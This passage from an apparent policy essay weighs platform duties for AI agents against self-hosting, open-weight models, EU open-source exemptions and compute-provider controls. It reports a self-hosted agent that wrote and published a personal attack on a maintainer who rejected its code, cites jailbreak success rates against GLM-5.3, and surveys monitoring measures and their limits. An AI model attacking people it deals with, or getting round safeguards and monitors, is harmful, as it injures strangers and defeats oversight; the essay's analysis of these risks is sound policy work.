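For ordinary office work, even a year's lag may not matter, because a model that could match an invoice to a ledger last year can still do it. The lag matters most for new and dangerous abilities, because it gives defenders time. Anthropic at first gave only selected defenders access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated attacks on its own. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had access to a similar model. GLM-5.3 ended that head start after about five months.

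### Who would leave?

No reliable figure exists for the share of agents that people host themselves. Frameworks don't have to report back to their makers, and the AI Agent Index left frameworks out. Anthropic has charged separately for traffic from outside frameworks, so it must be able to recognise at least some of it. Model developers could therefore probably count the self-hosted agents that use their models. Nobody could easily count the agents that use open-weight models on private machines, which are also the agents that platform duties would be least likely to reach.

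Three groups might leave a regulated platform: firms that want to save money, users who want privacy and people who intend harm.

Cost alone is unlikely to drive a small firm to self-hosting. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, many people keep paying for the most capable model, while the cost of a particular task drops dramatically once a freely licensed open model can do it. But someone has to install, update and repair the software. If that takes the bookkeeping firm four hours a month at $50 an hour, self-hosting costs $2,400 a year in labour, eight times a $300 platform subscription. A duty that added $5 to the subscription wouldn't change the firm's decision. Even if it added $500, the firm would be more likely to move to a bigger platform with lower compliance costs per customer than to self-host.

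Running the software costs less per agent for a company with its own engineers and thousands of agents, because it can spread the same labour across all of them. Most of those who leave platforms to save money are therefore likely to be large or technically skilled firms. A platform may no longer be able to monitor such a firm, but the firm still has a registered address, auditors and customers who can sue it.

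Users who want privacy may leave because of the duty itself. A law firm that has promised its clients confidentiality may not accept a platform whose staff must read flagged conversations, however cheap the service is. If the firm moves only the framework to its own computers, a rented model still receives the documents, so it would also have to run an open-weight model or trust a laboratory's promise to delete the data. A platform could keep some of these customers by running its checks on their machines and asking them, not its own staff, to review most of the alerts.

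People who intend harm have the most to gain from leaving the platforms, because an open-weight model also frees them from the laboratory's safeguards. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separately identified GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI tested the earlier GLM-5.2 on hacking and risky biology tasks, and the model refused none of them.

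A self-hosted agent can also harm a stranger without its owner intending it. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a February 2026 case involving an OpenClaw-style agent. Its owner had reportedly told it to find bugs in software projects, propose fixes and write a blog. When a volunteer maintainer of one project rejected the agent's code, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The owner had given it little guidance and didn't read the post before it went up. No platform operator could hold the post for approval. A rule that treated everyone outside the platforms as either a harmless hobbyist or a criminal would overlook people like this owner.

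### Are the duties worthwhile if criminals can escape them?

Critics of platform duties can argue that the duties burden the wrong people. Honest customers pay for the checks and put up with the false alarms, while a determined attacker avoids both by downloading a model. If the worst harms come from such attackers, a legislator might spend years regulating platforms and prevent few of the disasters that prompted the law. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* makes a related argument about models, agreeing with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States and Britain, that nobody can now restrict AI's strongest hacking abilities to well-intentioned users. On this view, governments should concentrate on securing the computers that agents might attack.

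One answer is that honest businesses have no reason to escape checks that protect them, so payment approvals and access limits could prevent many losses even if every criminal left. Some criminals would stay, because setting up a capable model on a rented server takes time and skill, and a fraudster who buys a ready-made set-up depends on a seller who has to advertise and collect payment. Moving is harder for them than it was for spammers, who switched quickly from one domain ending to another because they only had to buy a different name.

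This answer is convincing for accidents and outside frauds, but much weaker for skilled attackers. Platform duties can at most delay them, so a government that wanted protection against them would need other measures. The duties are worthwhile if they reduce ordinary losses by more than they cost, and lawmakers should justify them on that basis, not as a defence against deliberate attacks.

Even that justification fails if the duties drive too many honest users away. Suppose each business on a platform loses an average of $100 a year to its agents' mistakes, and a duty halves that loss. Suppose also that a business that leaves to avoid the duty loses $200 a year, because it has neither the new check nor the platform's older safeguards. The duty then saves $50 for each business that stays and adds $100 in losses for each one that leaves, so total losses fall as long as fewer than a third leave.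 These numbers are invented, but they suggest that a useful duty would still reduce total losses if a moderate share of businesses left.

A strict duty could still drive more than a third of some groups, such as law firms and hospitals, off the platforms. Their accidents may also be the most serious, because their agents handle sensitive files. Platforms would also lose information about those accidents. If a self-hosted agent leaks a client's documents through a malicious connector, no platform can connect that leak with similar leaks elsewhere and warn the other victims.

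Whether customers leave therefore depends more on what the duty requires than on whether one exists. A requirement to offer an approval step for payments to new accounts is a small burden and reveals nothing to the operator, so few customers would leave over it. Most of the pressure to leave would come from duties to read customers' conversations or to verify the identity of every small user. Legislators could limit those duties to agents with dangerous permissions.

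### Why maintainers differ from hosts

A legislator worried about self-hosting might want to regulate framework developers, who have some influence because most users keep the default settings. OpenClaw 2.0, announced at the end of August 2026, added stronger sandboxing, role-based permissions, approval controls, better handling of passwords and other secrets, and auditing. Franzen describes these changes as part of a move from a personal tool towards software for whole organisations. A framework can therefore include many of the safeguards that lawmakers want from platforms.

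The maintainers of open-source agent software can't make anyone use its safeguards. A user can turn off the approval step, delete its code or keep running an older version. If a law required the maintainers to withdraw the software, tens of thousands of copies would remain on GitHub. If it required them to monitor or stop agents, they would have to change the software so that it reported to them or accepted their commands. That would create a serious security risk for every user, and anyone who objected could remove the change.

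They may also have few resources. Osawa and Drew's *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* describes volunteers struggling to keep up with the demands on the project. Volunteers who face fines can quit, and people would then keep using the software without security updates.

An organisation that runs the same software for other people can become a hosted platform, even though somebody else wrote the software. When a centre at the United Nations University (UNU) built a shared OpenClaw service, it had to write its own sign-in system because OpenClaw had none. It also put the agents in hardened containers and gave each user a workspace on its system. An organisation with this kind of setup can tell users apart and shut down a single workspace. A duty that applied to hosts would cover such an organisation but not the volunteers.

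EU law already draws roughly this line. Several of its main laws reduce or remove the duties of people who give software away:

- The AI Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless they are high-risk, are used for a prohibited practice or fall under the Act's transparency rules. OpenClaw's makers might therefore still have to design it so that people who receive its messages know they are dealing with an AI. Under the Act's recitals, makers can lose the benefit of open-source exemptions if they charge for the software or earn money from it in other ways, such as paid support.
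- The Cyber Resilience Act exempts open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity. It has a lighter set of rules for an "open-source software steward", an organisation that gives lasting support to free software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities and report certain vulnerabilities and incidents, but it can't be fined. The OpenClaw Foundation may well count as one.
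- The revised Product Liability Directive excludes free software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds the same software into a commercial product can be liable if a defect in it causes harm.

These exemptions protect the maintainers, not everyone who uses their work. A company that sold a hosted version of OpenClaw would have a supplier's ordinary duties. The bookkeeping firm would still be both provider and deployer under the AI Act if it ran OpenClaw in its office. But the Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use, so someone who runs an agent at home as a hobby doesn't have a deployer's duties. If the agent attacks a stranger's reputation, the victim has to rely on ordinary law, such as defamation law.

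The victim may find it easier to establish that the owner is responsible than to prove what the agent did. Yao notes that California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a claim simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. Yao proposes that courts use the log of exchanges between owner and agent to find where the agent departed from what the owner had authorised. The operator of a hosted platform holds that log, but a self-hosted agent's log is on the owner's computer, where the owner can delete it before anyone asks for it.

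### Which points of control survive?

Model developers, computing providers and online services may still be able to intervene when there is no agent platform. How much they can do depends on how much of the stack the user rents.

| Who might intervene | Own computer, rented model | Open-weight model on a rented server | Open-weight model on own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Can refuse requests or close the account | No control | No control |
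| Computing provider | Sees only the model developer as its customer | Can identify the customer and shut down the server | No control |
| Online service | Can check or refuse the agent | Can check or refuse the agent | Can check or refuse the agent |

Model developers can best see what a self-hosted agent is doing if it uses their models, and they can train those models to refuse. They lose this control when a user switches to downloaded weights, because the developer of an open-weight model can't recall it or repair its safeguards on other people's machines. Restricting access to the newest models can delay the spread of a dangerous ability, as it did with Claude Mythos Preview, but the measured gaps suggest a delay of months.

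Computing providers matter most for users who run large open-weight models on rented machines. *Beyond Training* explains how Heim and colleagues expanded Egan and Heim's proposal for customer checks into four roles for providers. A provider could secure valuable models and data on its servers, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify customers' claims about their work, and enforce rules by cutting off those who break them.

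The proposals were designed for training, where a few customers rent thousands of chips for months. *Beyond Training* argues that the same companies could do similar work when models are in use, but with more difficulty, because requests are small, numerous and often generated by software. A self-hosted agent might need a single server for an afternoon. An identity check on every rental of that size would also cover many students, laboratories and start-ups.

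Keeping records is the most practical of the four roles. If police trace an attack to a rented server, the provider could tell them who paid for it, unless the attacker used a stolen identity or a provider in a country that doesn't cooperate. Verifying a customer's work is much harder. The provider can measure how busy its chips are, but it can't tell from that alone whether an agent is writing invoices or forging them. To find out, it would have to inspect what the customer's software was doing, and *Beyond Training* notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a training run does. The provider could avoid reading everyone's data by enforcing the rules only after a credible complaint, but that wouldn't protect the first victim.

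*Beyond Training* also assesses 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use. But these 15 are ready only if the deployer cooperates and the user isn't especially skilled. None of the 20 is adequate against a state with strong technical abilities. With a self-hosted agent, the deployer may be the person the measure is meant to control. Retraining an open-weight model can also remove restrictions built into it, although controls outside the model can survive.

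Users can avoid computing providers by buying their own hardware. *Beyond Training* cites Gomes, who argues that restrictions on open-weight models only move the risk elsewhere unless governments also control the hardware. Hardware controls could slow down someone who wanted to run a thousand copies of a large model, but they would do little to stop someone from running one agent with a small model on a gaming computer, unless governments also restricted consumer electronics.

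Online services keep their control whatever stack an agent runs on, because the agent has to use somebody's service to move money, publish code or send email. A bank can require extra confirmation before a payment to a new account, whoever runs the agent. It also knows what is normal for its customer and doesn't need to know whether a person or an agent made the request. The site that carried the personal attack on the volunteer could take the post down without finding the agent's owner.

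Identity checks by these services also have limits. A self-hosted agent that uses its owner's password can look like the owner. An attacker with stolen credentials passes as someone else, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. A service that demands proof of identity for every visit will burden people who have no agent. A service may also use the check to keep out competitors, as Perplexity accused Amazon of doing.

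Each service can also protect only what passes through it. The bookkeeping firm's bank might stop a transfer to a forger, but no bank or shop is involved if the firm's connector copies invoices to a server owned by the connector's maker. The firm would have to stop that leak itself, for instance by blocking its agent's connections to unfamiliar addresses.
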